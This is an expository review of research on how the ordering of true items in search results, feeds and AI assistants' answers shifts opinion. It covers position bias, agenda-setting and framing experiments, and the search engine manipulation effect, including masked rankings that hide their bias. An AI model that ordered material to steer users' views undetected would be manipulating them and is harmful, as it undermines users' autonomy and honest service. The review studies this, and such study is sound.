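# Ranking-only influence by AI systems: how far order shifts opinion, and whether it is manipulation

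## What a ranking changes and how it could change an opinion

Search engines, social media feeds and AI assistants put existing material in an order before anyone reads it. Ranking-only influence is the effect of that order on people's opinions when every item is true. Suppose two people with no firm view on whether zoos should exist search for articles on the question. Both get the same ten accurate articles, five for zoos and five against, but one person sees the favourable articles first and the other sees the critical ones first. They may finish with different opinions, because most people start at the top and few read all ten.

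### Reordering and selection

A ranking-only intervention changes the position of existing items without writing new ones or altering any. The strictest case is pure reordering, where every item stays available and only the order changes, as on the two zoo pages. Selection means adding items to a list or feed, or leaving them out. Dropping two of the critical articles from the page would be selection, even though the eight remaining articles are all accurate.

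The boundary is clear on paper but less clear in real systems, because "available" covers both the article at the top of the page and the article on page five that almost nobody opens. The advertising network Chitika analysed visits from Google searches in one week of May 2013. MarketingProfs' *What's the Value of Being the Top Google Search Result?* reports that traffic in that analysis fell by 95% from the first page of results to the second, by a further 78% to the third and by 58% to the fourth, which leaves page four with about four visits in every thousand. A search engine that moved the five critical zoo articles to page five would only have reordered them under the definition, but almost no reader would see them.

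The same difficulty affects the best-known experiments in this field, on what the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson named the search engine manipulation effect (SEME). They published the work in 2015, and Epstein (2024) reprinted it in *America's Digital Shield* as an appendix to testimony before a Texas Senate committee. Every participant could reach the same 30 results, spread over five pages of six, and only the order differed between groups. This was pure reordering, but in the most lopsided version all six results on the first page favoured one candidate, so a participant who never left that page in effect received a one-sided selection.

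The problem is worse in feeds because they have no last page. A post that drops from tenth place to five-hundredth is still in the feed, but anyone who stops scrolling at the fiftieth post won't see it. An AI assistant that answers a question from three sources when it had thirty available has selected what to use, and the order of those three matters less. So anyone reading a study of ranking needs to know whether the set of items stayed fixed and how far down the list people went.

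### Position bias

Position bias is people's tendency to look at and open items near the top of a list more often than items lower down. To show its size, Epstein and Robertson cite the Chitika analysis, in which the first result drew 32.5% of clicks, the second 17.6%, and the whole first page 91.5%. The bottom item on the first page drew 140% more clicks than the top item on the second page, which suggests that having to turn the page reduces clicks by more than being one place lower would alone.

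These numbers call for some caution because they are thirteen years old and come from sites that carried one network's advertisements. Epstein and Robertson describe the sample as about 300 million clicks, while MarketingProfs describes it as tens of millions of ad impressions. More importantly, raw click shares don't separate the effect of position from the effect of quality. A good search engine puts the most useful page first, and people would click that page most often even if they read the whole list before choosing.

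Separating the effect of position from that of quality requires changing the order of the results. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues did this with college students in *In Google we trust* (2007), while tracking their eye movements. According to a later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, each student completed ten search tasks. One group saw Google's results in their original order, another saw the top two swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse order. The students strongly favoured higher positions even when the summaries there were less relevant to the task. They examined the page more closely when the order was worse, but not closely enough to make up for it. Position itself therefore draws clicks. The later study's title indicates that trust in Google had since weakened but not disappeared.

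### Four routes from rank to opinion

Position bias describes how an item's place in a list affects the attention it gets, which does not by itself show a change in opinion. That place could change what someone believes in at least four ways, which require different tests and remedies.

The most obvious way a ranking could change an opinion is by changing what people read. If people open mostly the top articles, and those mostly favour zoos, then people read mostly favourable articles. An exposure effect is a change in attitude that results from which items a person reads, and in what proportion. Reordering alone can produce one, even though it removes nothing. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) recorded the first step, from order to reading, in a study of 364 people with mild opinions on one of five questions, including the zoo question. Each participant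 saw ten results, five on each side. In the most one-sided arrangement, all the results for one side appeared above those for the other. When the supporting side was on top, 74% of the results people clicked supported the claim, and when the opposing side was on top, 68% opposed it.

An order effect is attitude change that follows from the sequence or rank of items, even among people who read the same items. One source of it would be the weight that a reader gives to whatever comes first. Psychologists speak of primacy when early information counts for more and of recency when late information does. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, from the early 1990s, is the usual starting point for predicting which of the two will occur. It treats a person as holding a current belief S, between 0 and 1, and adjusting it after each new item. In its simplest version, for evidence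 of strength s (also between 0 and 1), the rules are:

- after evidence in favour, new S = S + b × s × (1 − S)
- after evidence against, new S = S − a × s × S

The constants a and b are the person's sensitivity to contrary and to supporting evidence. The term at the end of each rule scales the change by how far the belief can still move in that direction. A strong belief can fall further than it can rise, so the same contrary article lowers a confident reader's belief more than a doubtful reader's. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

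For example, a reader might start with a belief of 0.50, with both constants at 0.4 and each article at full strength. A favourable article followed by a critical one moves the belief up to 0.70 and then down to 0.42. In the opposite order, the same articles move it down to 0.30 and then up to 0.58. In both cases, the reader ends up leaning towards the article read last. Order makes no difference when all the articles point the same way. Each favourable article, for instance, closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 1, and the result is the same whichever fraction comes first. According to Ibrahim and Shehata, the model predicts that mixed evidence should produce strong recency and consistent evidence should produce no order effect.

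This counts against the idea that the top of a list persuades because it is read first. On this model, a reader who worked down the zoo page and revised their opinion after every article would end up closer to the side at the bottom. The model predicts primacy only when the task is short and simple and people give a single judgment at the end. For complex material, it predicts recency whether people revise as they go or judge once at the end. Draws and colleagues nonetheless thought primacy was more likely in web search, because people read so few items there.

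In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, and varied which set came first. People who gave a judgment after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Among those who judged only after reading a whole set, the order made no significant difference. The recency effect also disappeared in a follow-up with 93 people, who judged the first set piece by piece and the second as a whole. The model predicts recency for both kinds of judgment in a task this complex, so its prediction held for step-by-step judgment and failed for judgment at the end. Someone who opens a few articles and then makes up their mind is probably closer to judging at the end, although a mock trial in which everybody reads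 everything is very different from a search page.

People can also treat rank as a recommendation. Epstein and Robertson attribute the click pattern to people trusting search companies to put the most suitable results first, and add that users generally have no idea how results are ranked. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in Epstein's series, suggests a reason for this trust. Most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the top result gives the correct answer. People learn through repetition that the top result is right, and they carry the habit over to questions with no single right answer, such as which brand of guitar is best. This explanation is plausible, but it is still a hypothesis.

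This kind of trust could act at two points. It makes people more likely to open the top article, which changes what they read and so contributes to an exposure effect. It might also make them believe an article more because of its rank, which would be an order effect. The experiment by Pan and colleagues is evidence only about what people choose to open. Testing for an order effect would require giving people the same article under different ranks and asking how convincing they found it.

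The last way a ranking could change an opinion is by changing what readers believe about other people's views. A reader who sees five favourable articles in a row may conclude that most informed opinion favours zoos, or, on a news page, that most people are worried about the subject at the top. Headlines alone are enough for this. The inference has some basis, because search engines rank pages partly by popularity. Epstein and Robertson also describe a possible "digital bandwagon effect", in which popular views rise in the ranking, win more supporters there and rise again. They built a mathematical model of this loop, which they called highly conjectural and, for now, unverifiable.

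The limited direct evidence points the other way, at least for a list of ten results. Draws and colleagues asked participants how varied the results had seemed, and the answers did not differ between a well-mixed page and one that put all five results for one side at the top. They calculated that the data were about 31 times likelier if the arrangement made no difference to perceived variety than if it did. Perceived variety is not quite the same as a belief about what most people think, so ranking could still affect that belief. People who do not notice that a page is lopsided are also less able to correct for it.

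### The ten articles worked through

Click rates from the study by Draws and colleagues can illustrate how much position bias alone could change what someone reads. They ran from roughly 0.55 for the first result to roughly 0.15 from the sixth downwards. Suppose the chance that a reader opens an article is 0.55, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.20 for ranks 1 to 5, and 0.15 for each of ranks 6 to 10. (These are chances of opening each article, not shares of all clicks, so they can add up to more than one.) With the five favourable articles on top, the reader opens on average 1.80 favourable articles and 0.75 critical ones, so about 71% of the articles opened favour zoos.

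| Order of the ten articles | Favourable articles opened | Critical articles opened | Favourable share of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five favourable, then five critical | 1.80 | 0.75 | 71% |
| Alternating, a favourable one first | 1.40 | 1.15 | 55% |
| Five critical, then five favourable | 0.75 | 1.80 | 29% |

Even the alternating order favours one side a little, because something has to come first.

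Individual readers can differ widely from the average. If each decision to open an article is independent of the others, about half of all readers of the first page open articles from both sides, 40% open only favourable articles, 5% open only critical ones, and 4% open nothing. In the actual study, 20 of the 364 participants opened nothing, which is roughly consistent with this assumption. Reordering the articles without removing any thus gives two in five readers a one-sided set.

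The click rate also falls less steeply with rank than it does in ordinary searching. Participants had to stay on the results page for at least two minutes, and Draws and colleagues note that click rates in earlier studies dropped to about 0.03 by the tenth result. If all five lower ranks had a rate of 0.03 instead of 0.15, 92% of the reading would favour the side on top. That is a rough upper limit, because the 0.03 figure applies only to the last result. The calculation also leaves out titles and summaries, which would make exposure less one-sided, since people read them without opening anything and most would see at least a little of the other side.

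None of this shows that anyone's opinion changes, which depends on the reader. Two extreme cases mark out the range. Suppose that each favourable article multiplies a reader's odds that zoos should exist by 1.5 and that each critical one divides them by 1.5. A reader who starts at even odds, opens all ten articles and gives each its proper weight ends at even odds whatever the order, because the order of the multiplications and divisions does not affect the result. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, calls this property order independence and treats it as one of the benchmarks of correct reasoning from independent evidence.

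Suppose a reader opens only the top two articles and treats them as a fair sample of the evidence. With the favourable articles first, the reader's odds rise to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. With the order reversed, the probability falls to 31%. Two readers who started with the same opinion now differ by 38 percentage points, although both pages list the same ten accurate articles. The factor of 1.5 is an assumption, however, and the result depends heavily on it. If each article shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.1, the two readers end at 55% and 45%. We cannot tell from click data which factor is closer to the truth.

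The movable reader's mistake is failing to correct for how the two articles they read came to be on top. Another reader who also stopped after two articles, but knew that the page had grouped articles by side, could infer that five comparable articles for the other side were further down, and stay close to even odds. That correction requires knowledge of the ranking that, according to Epstein and Robertson, search engine users mostly lack.

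Real people fall somewhere between the two. Sarnoff had participants estimate which of two states was true from four signals that arrived one at a time, and varied when the one conflicting signal appeared. Most participants reached much the same belief whatever the order. Between a quarter and a third overreacted to a conflicting signal that had just arrived, which moved their estimates by 25 to 57 percentage points depending on the condition. All participants saw every signal, so the finding concerns order effects alone. It suggests that many people who read all ten zoo articles would resist the order quite well, and that readers who stop before the sixth are more vulnerable.

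How much ordering changes real opinions has to be measured, and it depends on how people distribute their reading, how persuasive the articles are, and how long any change lasts. Measuring the size of the effect cannot settle whether causing it on purpose is manipulation. A page that happened to list its articles by date could shift many readers without anyone intending it. A deliberate attempt to steer readers could also fail to change anyone's opinion, and accounts of manipulation differ on what, beyond the intention, would make that attempt wrong.

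## What agenda-setting and framing research shows about emphasis

Editors ranked true stories long before search engines did. Newspaper editors choose which story leads the front page and which goes on page twelve, and television producers choose which report opens the broadcast and which never airs. Since 1968, researchers have measured how these choices affect audiences, and their work is the oldest evidence on whether emphasis can move opinion. Most of it concerns selection, meaning which stories are included, because adding a story to a broadcast is easier than showing that its position mattered.

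### The Chapel Hill correlation

Agenda setting is the effect of news prominence on which issues people consider important. The usual statement of the idea comes from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is very successful in telling them what to think about. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested this in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign and published the results in 1972. They asked 100 registered voters who had not yet settled on a candidate what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much the newspapers, magazines and broadcasts reaching the town covered the same problems. Across five main issues, the correlation between media emphasis and voters' concern was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match.

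A correlation that high could still have different causes. Voters may have taken their priorities from the news, or editors may have covered what already worried their readers. Events could also have driven both, in a year with a war abroad and riots at home. The study took its measurements at one time, so it could not distinguish these explanations. Many researchers copied the design. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, described the cumulative result as "considerable confusion", with scholars still disputing which way the influence ran.

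Later studies mostly found a weaker match. Wayne Wanta and Salma Ghanem pooled 90 of them in a 2007 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.53. Pooling gives a more precise estimate of the correlation, but it doesn't establish the direction of causation, because most of the pooled studies were also correlational.

The Chapel Hill figure also describes the town as a whole, and individual residents may have matched the news much less closely. *Who Is Affecting Who*, a 2022 study of Twitter, compared the issues that professional media covered with the individual agendas of 72,344 users. The average correlation was only 0.20. About 30% of users had a significantly positive correlation, and 18% had a negative one.

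A weak match for individuals can produce a very strong match for a group. Suppose each person's priorities correlate with the news agenda at r, and everything else that shapes those priorities differs independently from person to person. Averaging the priorities of n people cancels most of the individual differences, and the correlation between the group's average and the news agenda becomes

R = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r²)

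If the priorities of 100 people each correlate with the news at r = 0.20, their combined priorities correlate with it at R = 0.90. The group figure may be what matters to a politician who reads polls, but it greatly overstates how closely any one reader's priorities match the news.

### Edited newscasts

Iyengar and colleagues addressed the question of causal direction by changing the news. They recruited residents of New Haven, Connecticut, through classified advertisements, paid them $20 each, and told them the study was about how the public evaluates news programmes. On the first day, participants rated the importance of several national problems. On each of the next four days, they came to a converted university office and watched what they believed was the previous evening's network newscast. The researchers had inserted archived reports on one problem into the middle of the programme,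 usually cutting an unrelated story to make room. Participants rated the problems again 24 hours after the last broadcast.

The first experiment was in November 1980, with 13 people who saw four reports on weaknesses in American defence and 15 who saw none. The second, in February 1981, had 44 participants in three groups. Each group saw repeated coverage of one problem (defence, pollution or inflation) and nothing on the other two. The importance scale ran from 4 to 20. The table shows the change in each group's rating, adjusted for starting ratings, so a positive number means a larger rise than the starting ratings predicted.

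| Experiment and problem | Viewers of the added stories | Other viewers | Problem's rank among those who saw the stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1980, defence | +0.90 | −0.79 | 6th to 2nd |
| February 1981, defence | +0.76 | −0.44 and −0.34 | 6th to 4th |
| February 1981, pollution | +1.53 | −0.71 and −0.23 | 5th to 2nd |
| February 1981, inflation | +0.11 | −0.11 and −0.06 | |

The changes in rank look larger than the changes in rating. In the first experiment, defence rose four places on a difference of 1.7 points between groups, about a tenth of the scale, so the problems in the middle of the list must have had similar ratings. Inflation did not move, which Iyengar and colleagues attribute to participants having already rated it 18.5 out of 20 before they saw the edited broadcasts. The same ceiling would limit any ranking that promoted an issue people already worried about.

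These experiments were small, and their results are less certain than the significance tests suggest. The researchers randomly assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people to a condition, and the people in a session watched together and sometimes chatted. The second experiment's effective sample size was therefore closer to its nine groups than to its 44 participants. Still, coverage raised perceived importance in three of the four comparisons, and random assignment rules out viewers' concerns as the cause of the coverage.

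It is less clear why the coverage worked. Viewers may have worried more about defence because the reports gave them a reason to, such as the army being short of equipment, or because the subject kept coming up. Participants who remembered more of the reports did not change their ratings more, as they should have if learning were the explanation. The correlation between the number of stories recalled and the change in importance was slightly negative in both experiments, and not significant. But participants who listed more objections to the reports raised their ratings less, with a correlation of −0.40, and those who knew most about politics objected most. Iyengar and colleagues conclude that the poorly informed are the most open to agenda setting.

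These experiments all tested selection. The added reports always went into the middle of the programme, so their number varied but their position hardly did. Iyengar and Kinder altered the order of stories as well as the emphasis on them in *News That Matters* (1987). They concluded that a lead story raises the importance viewers give an issue more than a later story does. This is the television research closest to pure reordering, and it fits the eye-tracking and click findings about the top of a results page.

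An advantage for the lead story could have two causes, however. Viewers may pay less attention as the programme goes on, which would make it an exposure effect. Or they may take the lead position as a sign that the editors think the story matters most, which would make it an order effect. The second explanation is more plausible for opinions about importance than for most other opinions, because the running order of a newscast is a professional judgment about importance and viewers can reasonably treat it as evidence.

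### A randomized test with working newsrooms

Few researchers can randomize what real news organisations publish. King, Schneer and White (2017) did so in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, after almost five years of negotiation with 48 mostly small American outlets. They ran 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. In each, two to five outlets agreed to write about a shared subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly picked one for publishing the stories. In the other week, the outlets published as usual.

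On the first day after publication, Twitter posts about the whole policy area rose by 19.4% (about 4,400 posts). The number of different people posting rose by 23.9%, so the increase did not come from the same few users posting more. The effect faded to roughly nothing by the sixth day. Over the whole week, posts rose by 10.4%. King and colleagues' headline figure of 62.7% compares the week's extra posts with the volume of a single average day. The response was large for about three articles from small publications, and it was similar among Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and the regions of the country.

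The experiment measured what people posted about, which is only indirect evidence of what they think important. Its intervention also resembles ranking less than the edited newscasts did, since the outlets wrote new articles that would not otherwise have appeared that week. But it studied people in ordinary life rather than in a university office, and more coverage of a subject still produced more discussion of it, even with competing news available everywhere.

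King and colleagues also found that the balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points toward the views in the published articles. This might be persuasion, or it might equally be that people who already agreed with the articles had a new reason to speak up. The researchers say that individuals may or may not have changed their views.

Anand, King and colleagues (2025) later measured opinions directly in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*. They worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, on articles about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Between December 2022 and October 2023, about 15,000 participants across four experiments read either a true or a false version of the news, presented as either journalism or paid content. The version they read had a large effect on their factual beliefs, but approximately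 zero effect on their political attitudes and policy preferences, at least in the short term.

This study tested accuracy rather than emphasis, so it provides little evidence about how much a story's position matters. It does bear on whether changing people's beliefs changes their policy preferences. If replacing the facts in an article doesn't change readers' policy preferences, then moving one accurate article up a list is unlikely to change them much by informing people. Crime and the economy are familiar subjects, though, and this limit may not hold for subjects on which people have no settled view.

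### Priming, and whether it is something else

Making an issue more important to voters could change their votes without changing their positions on it. Priming occurs when the prominence of issues in the news influences which ones people use to judge leaders or policies. For example, a voter might think the president has handled the economy well and defence badly. After a week of reports on defence, the voter may judge the president mainly on defence and so think less of the president overall, even though their opinion of each record hasn't changed.

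Iyengar and colleagues looked for this in the same two experiments by measuring how closely people's ratings of President Carter's record on one problem tracked their ratings of his overall performance. In the second experiment, the correlation for defence was 0.88 among viewers who had seen the defence stories and 0.53 among the rest. The corresponding correlations were 0.63 and 0.42 for pollution, and 0.63 and 0.39 for inflation. The first experiment had mixed results. Coverage of defence strengthened the correlation with ratings of Carter's overall performance from 0.38 to 0.59, but weakened the correlation with ratings of his competence from 0.58 to 0.03. Correlations from such small groups are very imprecise. With 13 people, an observed correlation of 0.59 is compatible with a true value almost anywhere between 0 and 0.87.

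A deeper problem with this kind of evidence is that a tighter link between two opinions does not show which one changed. *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz, 2009) bases a general objection to priming research on this problem. Suppose a voter supports a party but dislikes its pension plan, and pensions then dominate the news. Under priming, the voter keeps the same opinion about pensions but gives it more weight, and may abandon the party. Lenz's alternative is that the voter learns the party's position from the coverage, perhaps for the first time, and adopts it. In both cases, opinions on pensions and party choice agree better after the coverage than before, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish the two explanations.

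Interviewing the same people before and after the coverage can help distinguish priming from party-following. If priming is at work, people's original views on pensions should predict how their votes change. If they are following their party, their original party should predict how their views on pensions change. Lenz reanalysed four well-known cases of supposed priming with such panel data and found little evidence of it. Mostly, people learned their preferred party's or candidate's position and then adopted it.

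Matthews (2017), in *Issue Priming Revisited*, replied that Lenz's analyses had left out most of the people on whom priming could work. They largely excluded anyone who, in at least one interview, did not report voting or intending to vote for a major party. These undecided and wavering voters are the easiest to sway. Matthews included them, using data from six national elections, and found clear evidence of issue priming. Tesler (2014), in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, proposed a distinction that would fit both results, in which news attention primes firmly held attitudes and changes unsettled ones.

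The reply weakens Lenz's conclusion without restoring the original one. Priming seems to occur among voters without a fixed choice, while many committed partisans change their opinions to fit their party. Ranking would have different effects under the two processes. If a news page led with pensions for a month, priming would help whichever party already had the more popular pension plan, and someone who controlled the page could work out in advance which party that was. Under Lenz's account, the same coverage would push each party's supporters towards their own party's plan, making opinion more divided with no obvious gain for either party.

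Lenz's objection applies less neatly to the 1980 and 1981 experiments, in which people rated a president's record and had no party position to adopt. But a related doubt remains, because viewers who liked Carter may have raised their opinion of his defence record once the news made them think about it. Random assignment shows that the coverage tightened the link between viewers' opinion of Carter and their opinion of his defence record, but not which opinion changed.

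### Two kinds of framing

Framing is how the presentation of an issue, through wording or emphasis, influences opinion about it. The term entered communication research partly through agenda setting. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how the field expanded from studying the prominence of issues to also studying the prominence of their attributes, which brought it closer to framing. A newspaper that covers immigration every day makes immigration seem important, and if most of that coverage concerns crime, readers may come to think of immigration as a question of crime.

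Two rather different phenomena share the name. In equivalency framing, people receive logically identical information in different words. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem, published in 1981, is the standard example. They asked participants to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read these options:

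- Programme A saves 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

Of the 152 people in this group, 72% chose A. Another 155 people read the same options in terms of deaths:

- Under programme C, 400 people die.
- Programme D has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die.

Only 22% chose C, although A and C describe the same outcome. The expected number of survivors is 200 in all four programmes, but people preferred the certain option when it was described as lives saved and the gamble when the certain option was described as lives lost. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the problem in 36 samples as part of a large replication project and found the effect again, at roughly half the original size.

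Ranking cannot produce this effect by itself, because it does not change the wording of any item. But it can affect which existing wording readers see first. If one newspaper reports that a treatment saves 200 of 600 patients and another reports that 400 of the 600 die despite it, a search engine that ranks the first article higher leads readers to see the treatment described in terms of lives saved before lives lost.

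Emphasis framing is much closer to what a ranking does. It compares presentations that stress different considerations and are not logically equivalent. Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley (1997) showed people one of two television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Those who watched the free-speech report were more willing to let the Klan speak. Both considerations were real, and each report gave more room to one of them. A results page that listed five articles on free speech above five on public safety would do something similar without changing the articles.

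These experiments only partly resemble ranking, because they change content as well as emphasis. People who watch the report on free speech see different speakers, pictures and arguments from those who watch the other report, so the difference in tolerance could come from either the emphasis or the new arguments. Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus addressed this problem in a 2015 working paper and concluded that information changes opinions more than emphasis does. For rankings, this suggests that exposure effects are larger than order effects. People respond to what they have read, and giving one consideration more prominence adds less when they already have both.

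### How large framing effects are, and what competition does

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing. Across all contexts, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. A medium effect is conventionally about half a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, a random person who saw a favourable frame would hold a more favourable opinion than a random person who saw an unfavourable frame about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if framing had no effect.

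That average comes mostly from experiments that showed each participant only one frame. When participants saw competing frames, which Amsalem and Zoizner consider more realistic, the effects were small. By the same convention, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which would lower the 64% to about 56%.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman's experiments, published in 2007, explain some of this drop. The two researchers gave participants arguments about a plan to control urban growth and about a hate group's request to hold a rally. They pretested the arguments for strength, then varied how many each participant saw and from which sides. Two strong arguments on opposite sides left opinion near where it would have been without either. Hearing the same argument again added little. Framing still affected opinion when a strong argument faced a weak one, because the strong one won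 out and the weak one could even backfire.

The finding about repetition affects how to estimate the influence of a one-sided page. In the zoo example, each favourable article multiplied a reader's odds by the same factor, so five articles had far more effect than two. But if the articles mostly repeat one argument, as news stories on the same subject often do, the first should have most of the effect and the rest should add little. Most of a ranking's influence would then come from controlling the first article or two that someone opens.

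For competition to weaken a frame's effect, readers also have to see both sides. Chong and Druckman made sure that participants in the competitive conditions did. A search page with five articles for zoos and five against offers the same competition in principle, but in the worked example two readers in five opened only favourable articles. Their situation was closer to the one-frame experiments, so the larger effect is the better guide for them, while the small effect is the better guide for readers who open articles from both sides.

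In 2010, Chong and Druckman tested the effect of order again, this time presenting the same competing messages in different orders, days or weeks apart. Most people gave more weight to the message they had seen last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who evaluated each message carefully when they received it held on to their first opinion. This is nearly the reverse of Qiao and Lagnado's mock trial, in which people who judged the evidence piece by piece were the ones swayed by the latest evidence. But the trial took place in one sitting, so people had little time to forget. Someone who reads three articles in ten minutes is in a similar position to the mock jurors, while the 2010 result applies better to someone who sees a story in a feed and its rebuttal two weeks later.

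Single-exposure experiments can also underestimate the effect of framing. A participant who has heard the free-speech argument for years may already have been persuaded by it, so hearing it again in a laboratory changes nothing, even if it was influential when new. These experiments can just as easily overestimate the effect, because a participant who must read a frame without distractions gives it more attention than most people give the news. Nobody knows how far these two biases offset each other.

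### From newscasts to rankings

The finding that carries over best to ranking is that more coverage makes a problem seem more important, as it did in the edited newscasts. In the experiments with working newsrooms, more coverage also increased public discussion of a subject. The evidence that prominence changes people's positions on an issue is weaker. Readers of the German news site learned different facts but kept their policy preferences. Where news attention coincided with changed opinions, Lenz found that people were adopting the view of a party they already preferred. The main exception is the medium-sized effects in framing research, which come largely from experiments that changed the words people read.

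Evidence from digital platforms supports the first links in this chain. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes an experiment in which 585 people browsed trending feeds that contained the same posts in different orders. A post's rank affected how much people engaged with it. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that even minor changes to ranking algorithms or page layout can affect how important content seems and how many people it reaches. Feed studies that ask people about their political priorities are a closer test, because people can engage with a post without being concerned about its subject. One such study, on X, recorded a shift in those priorities.

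Feeds differ from newscasts in ways that could make agenda setting stronger or weaker. Viewers of an evening newscast all saw the same stories in the same order, which editors chose at least partly by what they thought mattered. According to the 2025 survey, a topic's prominence on platforms increasingly depends on how well it provokes engagement, and the order is personalized for each user. Rank is therefore worse evidence of importance for a user than it was for a television viewer, because the top post may be there only because similar users clicked on it. Personalized feeds could also raise different issues for different people, so each person's priorities might change considerably while the national average stayed the same. That would be the opposite of the Chapel Hill pattern, where weak individual matches could add up to a strong collective one.

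Search differs more fundamentally, because someone who types a question about zoos has already decided that zoos are worth thinking about. The ranking can do little to put the issue on their agenda, but it can still influence which aspect they consider first, such as conservation or captivity, and which side's case they read. Only the framing experiments tested that kind of influence, and they generally gave each group different text to read. With a ranking, everyone gets the same articles in a different order and decides when to stop reading.

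## Experiments with biased search rankings

In public debate, people often cite Epstein and Robertson's results on the search engine manipulation effect (SEME) as shifts of 20%, 37% or 80% of voters. Those figures are percentage increases in the favoured candidate's initial support, so they are larger than the share of people who changed their minds. In percentage points, the shift was between 16 and 28 among Americans choosing between two Australian politicians they had barely heard of, and under 4 among Indian voters during a real election.

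### The mock search engine

Epstein and Robertson ran five experiments in 2013 and 2014. Each of the first three had 102 participants from the San Diego area, who read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals for prime minister of Australia in 2010. Participants rated both candidates and said which one they would vote for. They then researched the candidates on Kadoodle, a mock search engine that looked much like Google, for 15 minutes or until they felt ready to decide. Afterwards they answered the same questions.

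All groups had the same 30 search results, each linking to a copy of a real web page. Three independent raters had judged how far each page favoured either candidate. A third of the participants saw the most pro-Gillard pages first, the neutral ones in the middle and the most pro-Abbott pages last. Another third saw the reverse order, and the rest saw an order that favoured neither candidate. Participants were assigned to groups at random, and the assistants supervising the sessions did not know the hypothesis or anyone's group.

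The researchers chose a foreign election so that participants would have almost no prior opinion of the candidates. Participants rated their familiarity with them at 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. They searched for about ten and a half minutes on average and spent most of that time on the first page of results.

The fourth experiment repeated the design online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. For the fifth, Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 parliamentary election. Each ranking favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi.

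### What vote manipulation power measures

The main measure in these experiments is vote manipulation power (VMP). Let x be the number of people in the biased groups who choose the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ the number who do so afterwards. Then

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

The favoured candidate is the one a participant's ranking put first. The count therefore pools Gillard's votes in the pro-Gillard group with Abbott's votes in the pro-Abbott group, and it leaves out the neutral group. Multiplying the VMP by the favoured candidate's starting share converts it into percentage points. If half the participants chose the favoured candidate at the start, for example, the shift in points is half the VMP.

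| Experiment | People in biased groups | Votes for favoured candidate | VMP | Shift in percentage points | Showed awareness of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 68 | 31 → 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 | 25% |
| San Diego, light mask | 68 | 30 → 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 | 15% |
| San Diego, stronger mask | 68 | 30 → 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 | 0% |
| US online, stronger mask | 1,400 | 701 → 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 | 8.6% |
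| India, 2014 election | 2,150 | 728 → 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 0.5% |

(A mask is a small change to the ranking that makes its bias harder to notice.)

The San Diego experiments were too small to measure the size of the effect well. In the first, 14 of the 15 extra votes came from the pro-Gillard group, which went from 8 Gillard supporters out of 34 to 22. The pro-Abbott group went from 23 Abbott supporters to 24. People who know almost nothing about two candidates are close to guessing, so a group that starts as far from an even split as the pro-Gillard group did would probably move closer to one when asked again, even without a biased ranking. Comparing the groups after the search avoids this problem. Gillard then had 22 of 34 votes in the group whose ranking favoured her and 10 of 34 in the other, so the ranking probably had an effect. But opinions this weak also change for other reasons.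 In the second experiment, the neutral group went from 14 Gillard supporters to 22 even though its ranking was unbiased.

The US online experiment is much firmer evidence, and in it the ranking helped both candidates about equally. Gillard gained 172 votes among the 700 people whose ranking favoured her, and Abbott gained 88 among his 700. But the neutral group also moved towards Gillard, by 44 votes, which suggests that the pages as a whole made her look like the better candidate. After adjusting for that shift, the gain was 18.3 percentage points for Gillard and 18.9 for Abbott.

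In *Watching the watchers*, Katharina Zweig recalculated the results from the published counts and concluded that the VMP strongly exaggerates them. Zweig mainly objects that the measure in effect adds the shift for one candidate to the shift for the other, although anyone manipulating a real election would favour only one. The US online results support this objection, since the two groups' shifts of 24.6 and 12.6 points add up to almost exactly the VMP. Epstein and Robertson add to the confusion by describing the VMP, at one point, as the proportion of undecided voters whom a ranking can sway. In their largest American experiment, that proportion was about 19%, while the VMP was about 37%.

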